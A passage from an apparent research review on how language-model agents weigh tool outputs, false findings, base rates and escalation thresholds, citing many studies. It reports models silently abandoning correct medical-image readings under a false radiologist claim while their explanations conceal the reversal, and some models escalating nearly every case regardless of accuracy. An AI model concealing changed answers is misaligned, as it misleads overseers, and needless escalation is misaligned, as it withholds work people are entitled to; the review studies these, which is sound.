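The agent did miss some better options. For papers whose neighbours mostly shared a class, the same Qwen model reached 81% when, instead of the classifier, it had a tool that listed the neighbours' known labels. A perfect selector, using hindsight to pick the right answer whenever one was available, would have reached 93%. But the researchers estimated that, across all the papers, a rule using information such as the classifier's confidence could close only a sixth to a third of the gap between the agent and the perfect selector. All these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may use the confidence better.

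### A false finding from a tool or from a radiologist

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested whether agents abandon correct answers about medical images. Four Claude models answered 20 yes-or-no questions from the images alone. The researchers then gave the models the opposite of the true finding, attributing it to either an image-analysis tool or a radiologist, and asked again. The table counts only cases in which the first answer was correct.

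| Model | Gave up the correct answer: tool | Gave up the correct answer: radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The experiment changed both the source of the finding and the way it arrived, so the last row suggests but doesn't establish that the strongest model trusts a radiologist far more than a tool. The tool returned its finding as structured data when the agent called it, while the radiologist's finding appeared unrequested, as ordinary text in the user's message. The model may have been deferring to a human expert, deferring to the user, or favoring prose over structured data. Some models also avoided the false finding by not calling the tool. Sonnet 5 didn't call it in 7 of its 15 cases, all of which the table counts as resistance,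 and it gave up the correct answer in 3 of the 8 cases where it did.

The sample is also small. The researchers planned to use 251 questions but stopped at 20, and all four models come from one company. Nine of Opus 5's 13 cases differed between the two conditions, all in the same direction, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is much less certain. When the researchers reworded the sentence that introduced the radiologist, the count for Opus 5 fell as low as 7 of 13.

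Opus 5 resisted the false tool partly because it mostly ignored what the tool returned. In 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the tool returned the true finding or the false one. It got 13 of the 18 right without the tool and 12 with the false tool. Since only two answers differed between the true and false tools, it got at most 14 right with the true tool, while copying that tool's findings would have given 18. A test with only false findings would have rated Opus 5 the safest of the four models, without showing how many correct answers it lost by ignoring true findings.

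The models' written explanations rarely showed that the models had changed their answers. Roy and colleagues used another language model to check whether each explanation mentioned a conflict with the supplied finding. Among the cases where a model gave up a correct answer, no explanation mentioned one in ten of the eleven combinations of model and condition, and two of 13 explanations did in the other. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normal, domed diaphragm. After the radiologist's false statement, it reported that the dome had disappeared and cited the image as evidence, without indicating that it had reversed its reading.

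Other experiments that vary how a claim is presented give mixed results. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for an item's colour code and allowed it to abstain. When a record contained a false code, the model adopted it in 57 of 60 trials if the record was a tool result and in all 60 if it was ordinary text in the same message. The model had no other evidence about the code, so it had little reason to reject the false one. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, it used the tool in all 144 trials and always answered correctly.

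In Yang and colleagues' experiment, six models adopted false search results at similar rates whether the results came from a tool (75.4%) or the user (77.4%), but they adopted false code outputs far more often from a tool (40.2%) than from the user (1.8%). *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) separates a model's stated trust in people and algorithms from the choices it makes after seeing their past performance. Asking a model whom it trusts is therefore a poor substitute for testing it with the actual tool and message format.

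### Recovering from a wrong result

A false result does less damage if later evidence corrects it. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports 3,175 runs of ReAct agents, which alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. The researchers took runs that had correctly answered questions requiring several facts, altered one essential tool output, and let each agent continue with unaltered tools. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged, and in 54.8% it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong.

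Recovery depended mainly on the model, with rates of 94% to 98% for GPT-4.1 and 71% to 78% for Llama 3.3 70B. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually failed to notice wrong evidence that was fluently written. A wrong but well-formed score from a detector would probably be just as hard to spot. Even when an agent notices that a search result is empty, it still has to work out what that means, which is a common problem in triaging security alerts.

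*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents did worse with persistently misleading tool results than with no results at all, but that clean results later in the run recovered much of the loss. A fraud detector is closer to the persistent case because it will normally return the same score if the orchestrator calls it again on the same transaction. Recovering from a misleading score therefore requires a different source of evidence.

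### What tools do to the agent's own confidence

Many systems escalate a case when the agent reports low confidence. This works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong, and tools can raise or lower its confidence in wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) measured the average confidence of Qwen2.5-3B on questions it got wrong, with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, confidence rose from 0.879 without tools to 0.901 when a prompt introduced a search tool, and to 0.948 after training with the tool. On a set of mathematics problems, where the tool ran code, confidence fell in the same two steps from 0.971 to 0.913 and then to 0.890.

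Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools. They say search results are noisy and open-ended, while code returns a definite result that can expose a mistake. But the two tools were also used for different tasks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tool. Even the lowest of these figures is far too high for answers that were all wrong. A narrow model's output is as tidy as a code result but can be as unreliable as a search result. No one appears to have tested how it affects an agent's confidence.

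Training can reduce the overconfidence. The researchers rewarded search agents for both correct answers and well-judged confidence. With q as the stated confidence, their main reward was

- for a correct answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- for a wrong answer: −β₂q²

where β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence matters. A correct answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so the agent can't do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. Training with rewards of this kind reduced calibration error by up to 68%, with accuracy close to that of agents rewarded only for correct answers.

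### Learning which tool to trust

An agent can also learn from experience how reliable each tool is. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained a chest X-ray agent that consults two medical vision-language models, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B. These tools answer questions in words and are broader than a typical narrow model. When the tools disagreed during training, the agent chose which to trust and earned a reward if its final answer was correct. In this way, it learned which tool was better for each kind of question.

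When the tools disagreed and at least one was right, the trained agent chose a correct answer 63.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the best untrained method. Its overall accuracy was 73.8%, against 70.2% for the better tool alone. Huai and colleagues suggest that untrained agents favour whichever tool gives the more detailed answer, and give an example in which the longer answer was wrong. An orchestrator could favour a wordier source over a narrow model's bare score for the same reason.

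The gain was uneven. In conflicts, the agent chose correctly 89.7% of the time on one of the three question sets but only 56.3% on another. Its training also applies to particular versions of the tools, so updating either tool could make that training out of date. A program that stores a separate reliability weight for each tool is easier to correct.

Some models can use reliability figures without special training if the rules are explicit. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests models on 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, check or take over. The prompt states the rules governing the partner's performance and the cost of each action, so the best choice can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B did in 56.5%.

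The weaker performers often bought tests that weren't worth the price. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test the partner, Gemini 3.8 Flash bought a test in 26 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. An orchestrator with this habit would waste money on extra lookups, or on human review of cases where the score is already enough to decide what to do. The partners were simulated and their rules were known, whereas a deployed agent often has to estimate how reliable a tool is.

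### How physicians compare

People also find it hard to give a tool's result the right weight. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to estimate the probability of a urinary tract infection in described patients, before and after seeing a test result. Some physicians saw a result from a dipstick, a familiar urine test, and others saw one from a hypothetical AI tool. Both had a stated sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%, so a given result should have changed the physicians' estimates by the same amount whichever tool it came from.

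The dipstick changed the estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the AI prediction changed them by 41% less. Of the physicians who saw the AI prediction, 34.1% barely responded to it in most cases, compared with 6.7% of those who saw the dipstick. The language models that adopted false results made the opposite mistake, although the studies aren't directly comparable because the physicians' experiment measured changes in probability, while most of the tests on language models counted changed answers. Doctors sometimes trust AI too much, too. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which false AI suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced mammogram readers from 82.3% to 45.5%.

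The physicians also misjudged what a negative AI result meant. With these error rates, a positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 0.80 / 0.40 = 2, while a negative one divides them by 0.60 / 0.20 = 3. A positive result should therefore raise a 50% probability of infection to 67%, and a negative one should lower it to 25%. Physicians treated a negative dipstick as more informative than a positive one, but they treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative, so they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

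In another test, Huang and colleagues showed physicians both results and told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. The dipstick result then added little or no new information, but these physicians changed their estimates almost as much as those who believed the two results were independent. An orchestrator could make the same error if it reads a fraud score and then treats the account history the score was based on as new evidence. Sharma's agent could have made this error because it saw both the score and the main features behind it.

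## Combining a score with the base rate

An orchestrator must always combine a yes-or-no flag with the base rate, but a calibrated score needs a correction only if the base rate has changed since calibration.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines prior shift as a change in how common each class is, while the cases within each class look the same as before. Fraud might become rarer, for example, while fraudulent payments keep the same mix of amounts, times and accounts. The correction is then

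corrected odds = odds of the score × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose half of the payments in a detector's calibration data were fraudulent, but only 2% of live payments are. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. The old base-rate odds are 1 and the new ones are 2/98, so the corrected odds are 4 × 2/98 ≈ 0.082, a probability of about 0.075.

Counts give the same answer. Of 100 calibration payments that scored 0.80, 80 were fraudulent and 20 were legitimate. Among live payments, fraud is 1/25 as common (2% instead of 50%) and legitimate payments are 1.96 times as common (98% instead of 50%). Scaling the counts to match gives 3.2 fraudulent payments and 39.2 legitimate ones, so about 7.5% (3.2 / 42.4) of live payments with this score are fraudulent.

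The formula works because calibrated odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Dividing by the old base-rate odds leaves the likelihood ratio, which prior shift doesn't change. A score of 0.80 represents a likelihood ratio of 4 if half the calibration cases were fraudulent, but 196 if 2% were. An orchestrator that doesn't know the calibration base rate therefore can't correct the score.

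It can make two opposite mistakes: omitting a correction that the score needs, or counting the base rate twice.

| Score received | Base rate in calibration data | Live base rate | Correct probability | Mistake | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50% | 2% | 0.075 | Using the score unchanged | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 2% | 2% | 0.80 | Lowering the score because fraud is rare | 0.075 |
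| 0.075, already corrected | 50% | 2% | 0.075 | Correcting it again | 0.0017 |

With a threshold of 0.20, the first two mistakes both lead to the wrong action. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 4, blocking 1,000 payments with a true fraud probability of 0.075 costs about 925, while releasing them costs about 300. Releasing 1,000 payments with a true probability of 0.80 costs 3,200, while blocking them costs 200. Double counting the base rate does more damage in this example, and it can look like good statistical practice. Reminding an orchestrator that fraud is rare helps it interpret a flag but misleads it about a calibrated score, which already takes the base rate into account.

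Correcting for the base rate does not remove errors in the original score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* shows that an error stays the same size in log odds but can change size in probability. If the score of 0.80 should have been 0.70, the corrected probability should have been 0.045 instead of 0.075, so an error of 10 percentage points shrinks to 3. When the correction is for a class that goes from rare to common, it can enlarge the error instead.

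### When the correction is valid

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, during which a classifier trained earlier should give higher probabilities. Correcting for the new base rate is reasonable if the disease produces the same symptoms as before and only the number of patients has grown. The correction can fail if a new kind of fraud raises the fraud rate, because the new frauds may look nothing like those in the calibration data.

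A change in the base rate doesn't always call for a correction. *Shift Happens* distinguishes prior shift from covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the probability of a positive outcome for any given set of features does not. Suppose a disease becomes more common at a clinic only because the clinic now sees older patients. If the narrow model is accurate and uses age as an input, its scores have already risen, and correcting them for the higher base rate would count the effect of age twice. The orchestrator needs to know why the base rate changed as well as by how much.

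It also needs an estimate of the new base rate, often before anyone knows which live cases are positive. The share of cases that a detector flags can supply one:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate flags 5.85% of cases, the estimated base rate is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 1%. When positive cases are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change this estimate a lot. If the false positive rate were 5.5%, the same share of flagged cases would imply a base rate of 0.4%.

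More elaborate methods use the scores themselves. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers often give overconfident probabilities, which need to be calibrated first. The correction can work very well when the estimate is good. In a simulation from *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), correcting with estimated class proportions gave nearly perfect calibration, almost the same as with the true proportions.

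Most of the following experiments use word problems to test whether a language model has the basic ability to give the base rate the right weight when interpreting other evidence. None gave the model a calibrated score with an old and a new base rate, so they don't directly test the correction or double counting.

### Stated base rates

Early language models showed little base-rate neglect, the tendency to give the base rate too little weight, when the problem looked like a textbook exercise. Petrova's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment by Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, answered medical questions in the role of 500 different clinicians. The model correctly calculated the probability of disease after a screening test about 94% of the time in one version of the problem and 93%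 in another version with a different disease prevalence. It was strongly susceptible to the other nine biases in the experiment.

Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found the same competence in the strongest of 15 models when the problem supplied all the figures. They then replaced the figures for the evidence with a description of a person. They told the models that psychologists had written descriptions of 100 professors, of whom 75 or 25, depending on the prompt, worked in computer science and the rest in the humanities. They then gave one description, supposedly chosen at random, and asked for the probability that this professor, Jason, was a computer scientist.

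The correct probability depends on how informative the description is, but a given change in the base rate should multiply the odds by the same factor for any description. Going from 25 to 75 computer scientists out of 100 raises the base-rate odds from 1/3 to 3, so with the same description, the odds in the answer should also rise by a factor of 9.

| Description | GPT-4o, 25% base rate | GPT-4o, 75% base rate | Factor for GPT-4o | Factors for all six models |
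|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9 | 3 to 9 |
| Typical computer scientist | 0.74 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| Typical humanities professor | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 1.0 to 1.6 |

The models, which date from 2023 and 2024, used the base rate when they had no other information and mostly ignored it when the description fitted a stereotype. GPT-4o answered 0.78 at the higher base rate and 0.74 at the lower one. If the first answer was right, the second should have been 0.28.

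People neglect base rates too. In the earlier studies that Li and Rui use for comparison, the odds people gave should have changed by a factor of 5.44 but changed by a factor of about 2. On a log-odds scale, that is about 40% of the correct change, compared with 10% for GPT-4o on the description of a typical computer scientist.

Li and Rui conclude that the models based their answers on how closely Jason resembled a typical member of each group. Sharma's fraud agent may have made a similar mistake when it overruled a score because the nearest past example was legitimate. Resemblance to one legitimate payment is weak evidence unless the agent also has an estimate of how often fraudulent payments resemble legitimate ones.

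### Base rates that the model has to supply

A tool may return a flag without any base rate, which leaves the language model to recall one or infer it from the case. Li and Rui tested recall with a student called Adam, whose description suggested agricultural and veterinary science, the smallest of three fields. The five models gave the highest probabilities to the fields with the fewest students, with correlations of −0.84 to −0.95 between field size and probability. The models' estimates implied that the description was barely informative, so their answers should have followed field size. When asked separately, GPT-4o put the share of students in Adam's apparent field at 2% to 4%, but while judging Adam it used figures between 10% and 30%.

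Medical questions show how large such errors can be. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared 100 answers from GPT-4 with those of 553 clinicians on five cases. Both estimated the probability of disease before a test (the pre-test probability) and again after the result. For asymptomatic bacteriuria (bacteria in the urine without symptoms), the correct pre-test figure was about 0.5%, but GPT-4's median estimate was 26% and the clinicians' was 20%. For pneumonia, the reference range was 25% to 42%, but GPT-4's median was 72% and the clinicians' was 80%. After a positive test, both groups had a median of 95%, against a reference range of 46% to 65%. GPT-4's average pre-test error was smaller than the clinicians' in all five cases, but it would still have been a poor source of base rates for a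 tool that needed them.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, compared language models with a narrow model on the records of 660 hospital patients, of whom 43% had sepsis, 16% had an arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) and 11% had congestive heart failure. The narrow model was a set of decision trees trained on patient measurements. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, both open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, received the same measurements as text. The researchers obtained probabilities from the language models both by asking for a percentage and by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

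Mistral's next-word probabilities always lay between 0.323 and 0.337. A constant prediction of 0.33 would be 0.10 too low for sepsis, 0.17 too high for arrhythmia and 0.22 too high for heart failure. Mistral's calibration errors were close to these gaps, at 0.07, 0.18 and 0.21 respectively, so most of the error came from giving almost the same answer whatever the base rate. The narrow model's errors were between 0.02 and 0.10.

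The stated percentages were no more useful. Their average AUC was 0.51, close to guessing, and they were unstable. Llama's calibration error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01 when the prompt also gave the patient's sex. Such a large change after one added detail makes the low error hard to rely on as a sign that the model had learned the base rate.

In poker, a player has to infer the base rate from the rules and the opponent's behaviour. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, to estimate an opponent's likely cards in two-player games. Over 1,084 estimates, it gave weak hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. Its estimates changed after the opponent acted, but the changes had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06) and were three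 to six times too large. The model may have misjudged how common weak hands are, rather than failed to use a correct base rate. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 represent the hidden parts of a game more accurately internally than in their answers, so the written estimates may also be less accurate than the model's internal ones.

Language models may also confuse how often people write about something with how often it happens. *MoBayes* (2026) compares a language model acting as a doctor with a system that passes the patient's symptoms to a separate Bayesian program. On 49 diseases, the language model's accuracy fell sharply for the rarest third, while the Bayesian program's stayed almost level. *MoBayes* attributes the fall to medical text, in which some diseases appear much more often than others. This is plausible, but the comparison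 doesn't prove it, because a doctor using the correct base rates would also favour common diseases and miss more of the rare ones.

### Whether models update their beliefs coherently

Researchers can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent even if no one knows the correct base rate. They ask the model for the probability of each hypothesis before and after seeing the evidence, and for the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. They then compare the model's updated probabilities with those Bayes' rule gives from its other answers. A model with a badly wrong base rate can still pass, because the test checks only consistency.

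Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, turned this idea into a measure called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. One of their examples concerns a speaker's favourite novelist, Shakespeare or Austen. The evidence is the remark "I prefer reading social observers." For each pair of hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, they calculated

- the expected update: log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]
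- the observed update: the log odds of c₁ against c₂ after the evidence, minus the log odds before it

The coefficient is the correlation between the two across 6,460 combinations. It ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and generally rose with model size. All the models were trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions or reason, so they differ greatly from a current orchestrator.

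A high correlation doesn't mean that the updates are the right size. A model that always moved half as far as it should in log odds would still have a correlation of 1. In the models with reported update sizes, updates were between 30% and 48% of the expected size. If the 48% figure applied to the detector with a likelihood ratio of 18, a flag would raise a 1% base rate to only about 4%, instead of 15%. Llama 3.1 70B's updates in poker were too large, so a single adjustment factor wouldn't work for every model.

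A language model can produce a better answer even when its update departs from Bayes' rule. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways for language models to incorporate evidence and measured how far each deviated from a Bayesian update, which the paper calls the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian. Others appeared to follow a learned rule of thumb, and these often did better on the final task. The researchers infer from this that the models' underlying probabilities were wrong.

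Forcing a model to apply Bayes' rule to its own estimates can make its answers worse when it overestimates the strength of the evidence. Suppose the base rate is 1% and a piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5, but the model estimates the ratio at 100. An exact Bayesian update gives 50%. An update half that size in log odds gives 9%, much closer to the correct 5%. A narrow model's measured error rates are a safer input to Bayes' rule.

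In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) ran two main studies and three pilots on GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). The first main study described a man and a woman who worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The researchers asked the model for the probability that each was the doctor, then told it that one of them had performed surgery and asked again. They also asked what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses perform surgery, and applied Bayes' rule to the model's own estimates.

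Both models came close to the Bayesian answer, but we can learn little from this about how they used the base rate. In at least 99% of trials, they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. The likelihood ratio is then infinite, so the person who performed surgery must be the doctor whatever the base rate. The order of the questions also mattered. Claude gave a probability of 100% in all 210 sessions where it first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, but its median answer was 95% when those questions came last.

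The other four experiments tested how the models judged someone else's use of base rates. In the doctor scenario, a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and "Person X" said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The pilot experiments first found that the models rated Person X poorly, then extended the test to butchers, firefighters and construction workers, and finally had the models divide a small sum of money. Claude gave Person X nothing but gave 15 cents to someone who said that the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave the two people about the same amount.

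In the second main study, the models made estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant before judging Person X. On scales from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1, compared with 3 to 4 for people. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models had just used base rates themselves. But if nurses never perform surgery, as the models said in the first study, then both people are certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. That could explain the low accuracy ratings, but not why the models also called the statement unjust. An orchestrator that reviews another system's decisions could similarly reject a valid base rate if it concerns a group of people.

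Past cases in the prompt can also override a stated base rate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule as flips accumulated, and most of their errors came from poor priors. The flips in the prompt outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. Similarly, if an engineer fills a fraud orchestrator's prompt with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate examples, the orchestrator might infer a base rate near 50% even if the instructions say 2%.

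### Written reasoning, code and counts

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that written reasoning helps. The researchers generated fictional worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, so a model couldn't rely on remembered facts. The prompt stated the base rate of each class and the probabilities linking classes to experimental results. The model chose experiments one at a time and updated its probabilities after each result. The researchers compared the updated probabilities with the exact Bayesian answer.

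Without extended reasoning, all five models tested made large errors. On the protein task and a version of Twenty Questions, their final success rates were at least 30% below those of a program that updated its probabilities exactly. With reasoning switched on, three open-weight models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 families, all from 2026, were almost exact on the protein task, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact program throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. The models often wrote thousands of words rechecking an answer that was already right, which would be expensive in a system that handles many cases.

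A harder version of the task had no exact formula, so a solver had to estimate the probabilities by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one by reasoning alone. Models without a way to run one made up results or used crude approximations. When the researchers gave Gemini a tool for running Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact program's performance. Correcting for prior shift takes only a few multiplications, but a code tool would remove the risk of arithmetic errors.

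These experiments don't include the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect result in Chu and Huang's scenarios suggests that such models no longer have serious trouble with arithmetic on stated probabilities. Neither experiment tests whether a model notices that a score from a real tool needs correcting.

Prompt wording can determine whether an older model does the calculation. In Li and Rui's professor problem, changing "indicate your probability" to "compute your probability" could make a model work through Bayes' rule and use the base rate. Rewording the prompt largely failed when the model had to recall the base rate. GPT-4o mentioned Bayes' rule but kept judging by resemblance through three increasingly explicit prompts. It calculated step by step only after the fourth, and it used inconsistent base rates.

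Asking a model for a specific calculation is more reliable than giving it a general warning about bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a set of judgement problems that included base-rate neglect, anchoring and two other biases. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024. The figure combines all four biases, so it doesn't show the prompts' effect on base-rate neglect alone.

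Expressing probabilities as counts, or natural frequencies, greatly helps physicians, but the evidence that it helps language models is much weaker. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (Araya, 2025) tested reasoning models on a puzzle for schoolchildren. A card is next to a cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is near and 10% when it isn't. The cat says the card isn't near. In 100 cases, the cat would say this 18 times when the card was near and 9 times when it wasn't, so the card is probably near (18 of 27). The models used counts only when the prompt suggested them, and even then inconsistently.

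Putting counts in the prompt doesn't ensure that a model will reason with them either. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), ChatGPT-3.5 received a breast cancer screening problem with 8 true positives and 95 false positives. The answer is 8 / (8 + 95), or about 8%. In March 2023, the model converted the counts back into probabilities and added 8/1,000 to 95/990, two fractions that refer to different groups of women. The error barely affects this answer, but it shows how a model can bring back the complexity that counts remove. Counts may still be worth including in a tool result for the people who check the decision.

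Training is another remedy. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (Van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes training language models to imitate the predictions of an optimal Bayesian model on tasks such as inferring a user's preferences from a series of choices. An orchestrator trained this way would still need the current base rate as an input, because it can't learn from training how common fraud will be next month.

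The orchestrator would also need the base rate for every case. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for related probabilities about future events, either in separate conversations or in one. In separate conversations, the answers broke the rules of probability more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An orchestrator that starts a new conversation for each transaction could therefore assume a different base rate each time unless the program supplies the same figure in every prompt.

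## Applying thresholds and cost ratios

After an orchestrator has read a score, decided how far to trust it and adjusted for the base rate, it must compare the resulting probability with a threshold. The threshold may follow from costs in the prompt or from a published rule, such as a clinical guideline. If the prompt gives neither, the decision depends on the language model's own tendencies.

### The threshold for escalating a case

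The threshold for blocking or releasing a payment assumes that the system must do one or the other. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study a different choice, in which a language model makes a prediction and then either acts on it or hands the case to a person. Escalating always costs the person's time. Acting costs nothing if the prediction is right and incurs an error cost if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the prediction is right, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × error cost, so escalating is cheaper when

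referral cost < (1 − p) × error cost

Solving for p gives the rule:

escalate if p < 1 − (referral cost / error cost)

If an error costs four times as much as a referral, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. It is 50% at a cost ratio of 2, 90% at 10 and 98% at 50.

Here p is the chance that the prediction is right, not the chance of fraud. A calibrated fraud score of 0.10 means "legitimate" has a 90% chance of being right, so at a cost ratio of 4 the orchestrator should release the payment. It should escalate only scores between 0.25 and 0.75. This band moves if a false alarm and a miss have different costs. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 4 and a review costs 0.4. At a fraud probability f, blocking costs 1 − f on average and releasing costs 4f, so review is cheapest when f is between 0.10 and 0.60.

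The rule also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong in 10% of cases, the average cost of a referral rises by 10% of the cost of an error. At a cost ratio of 4, this lowers the threshold from 75% to 65%.

A biased probability has the same effect as a wrong threshold. If a model overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points and applies the 75% rule, it will act whenever its true chance of being right is at least 65%. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) gives an example with support tickets. Sending a ticket to the wrong team costs 5 and passing it to a person costs 1, so the threshold is 80%. But when the researchers tried several cut-offs on the raw confidence of a simple text classifier, 0.60 gave the lowest average cost (0.461, compared with 0.537 at 0.80). The classifier was probably right more often than its confidence suggested.

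### Implicit thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models with the output of a decision tree, a real narrow model. The four main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. The prompt described the case and gave the tree's output for similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This figure works like a calibrated score for a broad group of applicants.

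Each test was a two-turn conversation. In the first turn, the model gave a one-sentence explanation and a prediction. In the second, it saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The basic prompt included no information about costs.

For each kind of case, the researchers then compared each model's escalation rate with the accuracy of the predictions. They estimated each model's implicit threshold by fitting a straight line to these points and finding the accuracy at which the line crossed a 50% escalation rate. The last column below gives the cost ratio at which that threshold would be correct, calculated by applying the escalation formula in reverse.

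| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. No cost ratio can justify that if referrals cost anything.

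Models from the same family differed widely in how cautious they were, and the larger model wasn't always the more cautious one. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one by 25 percentage points, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious than the smaller one by 38. For predictions that are 80% accurate, GPT-5-mini would act on most cases and GPT-5-nano would escalate most of them. A company that switched between the two could therefore send its reviewers many more or far fewer cases, even with the same prompt.

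The prompt gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. They are also rough summaries, because the models were not applying a sharp cut-off. Every model escalated less overall as accuracy rose, but some of the curves went up and down.

The researchers also removed the tree's finding from the prompt to see what accuracy the models would assume. They took each model's escalation rate without the finding and looked up the accuracy at which the same model had escalated equally often with it. The models' average assumed accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's averages were close, at 80% assumed and 78% actual, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its assumed accuracy was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. If a tool doesn't report its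 accuracy, even a model with the right threshold may apply it to the wrong accuracy estimate.

### Stated costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to tell the model the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. A decision counted as correct if the model escalated when accuracy for that kind of case was below 75% and acted when it was above. They also tested letting the models reason for longer.

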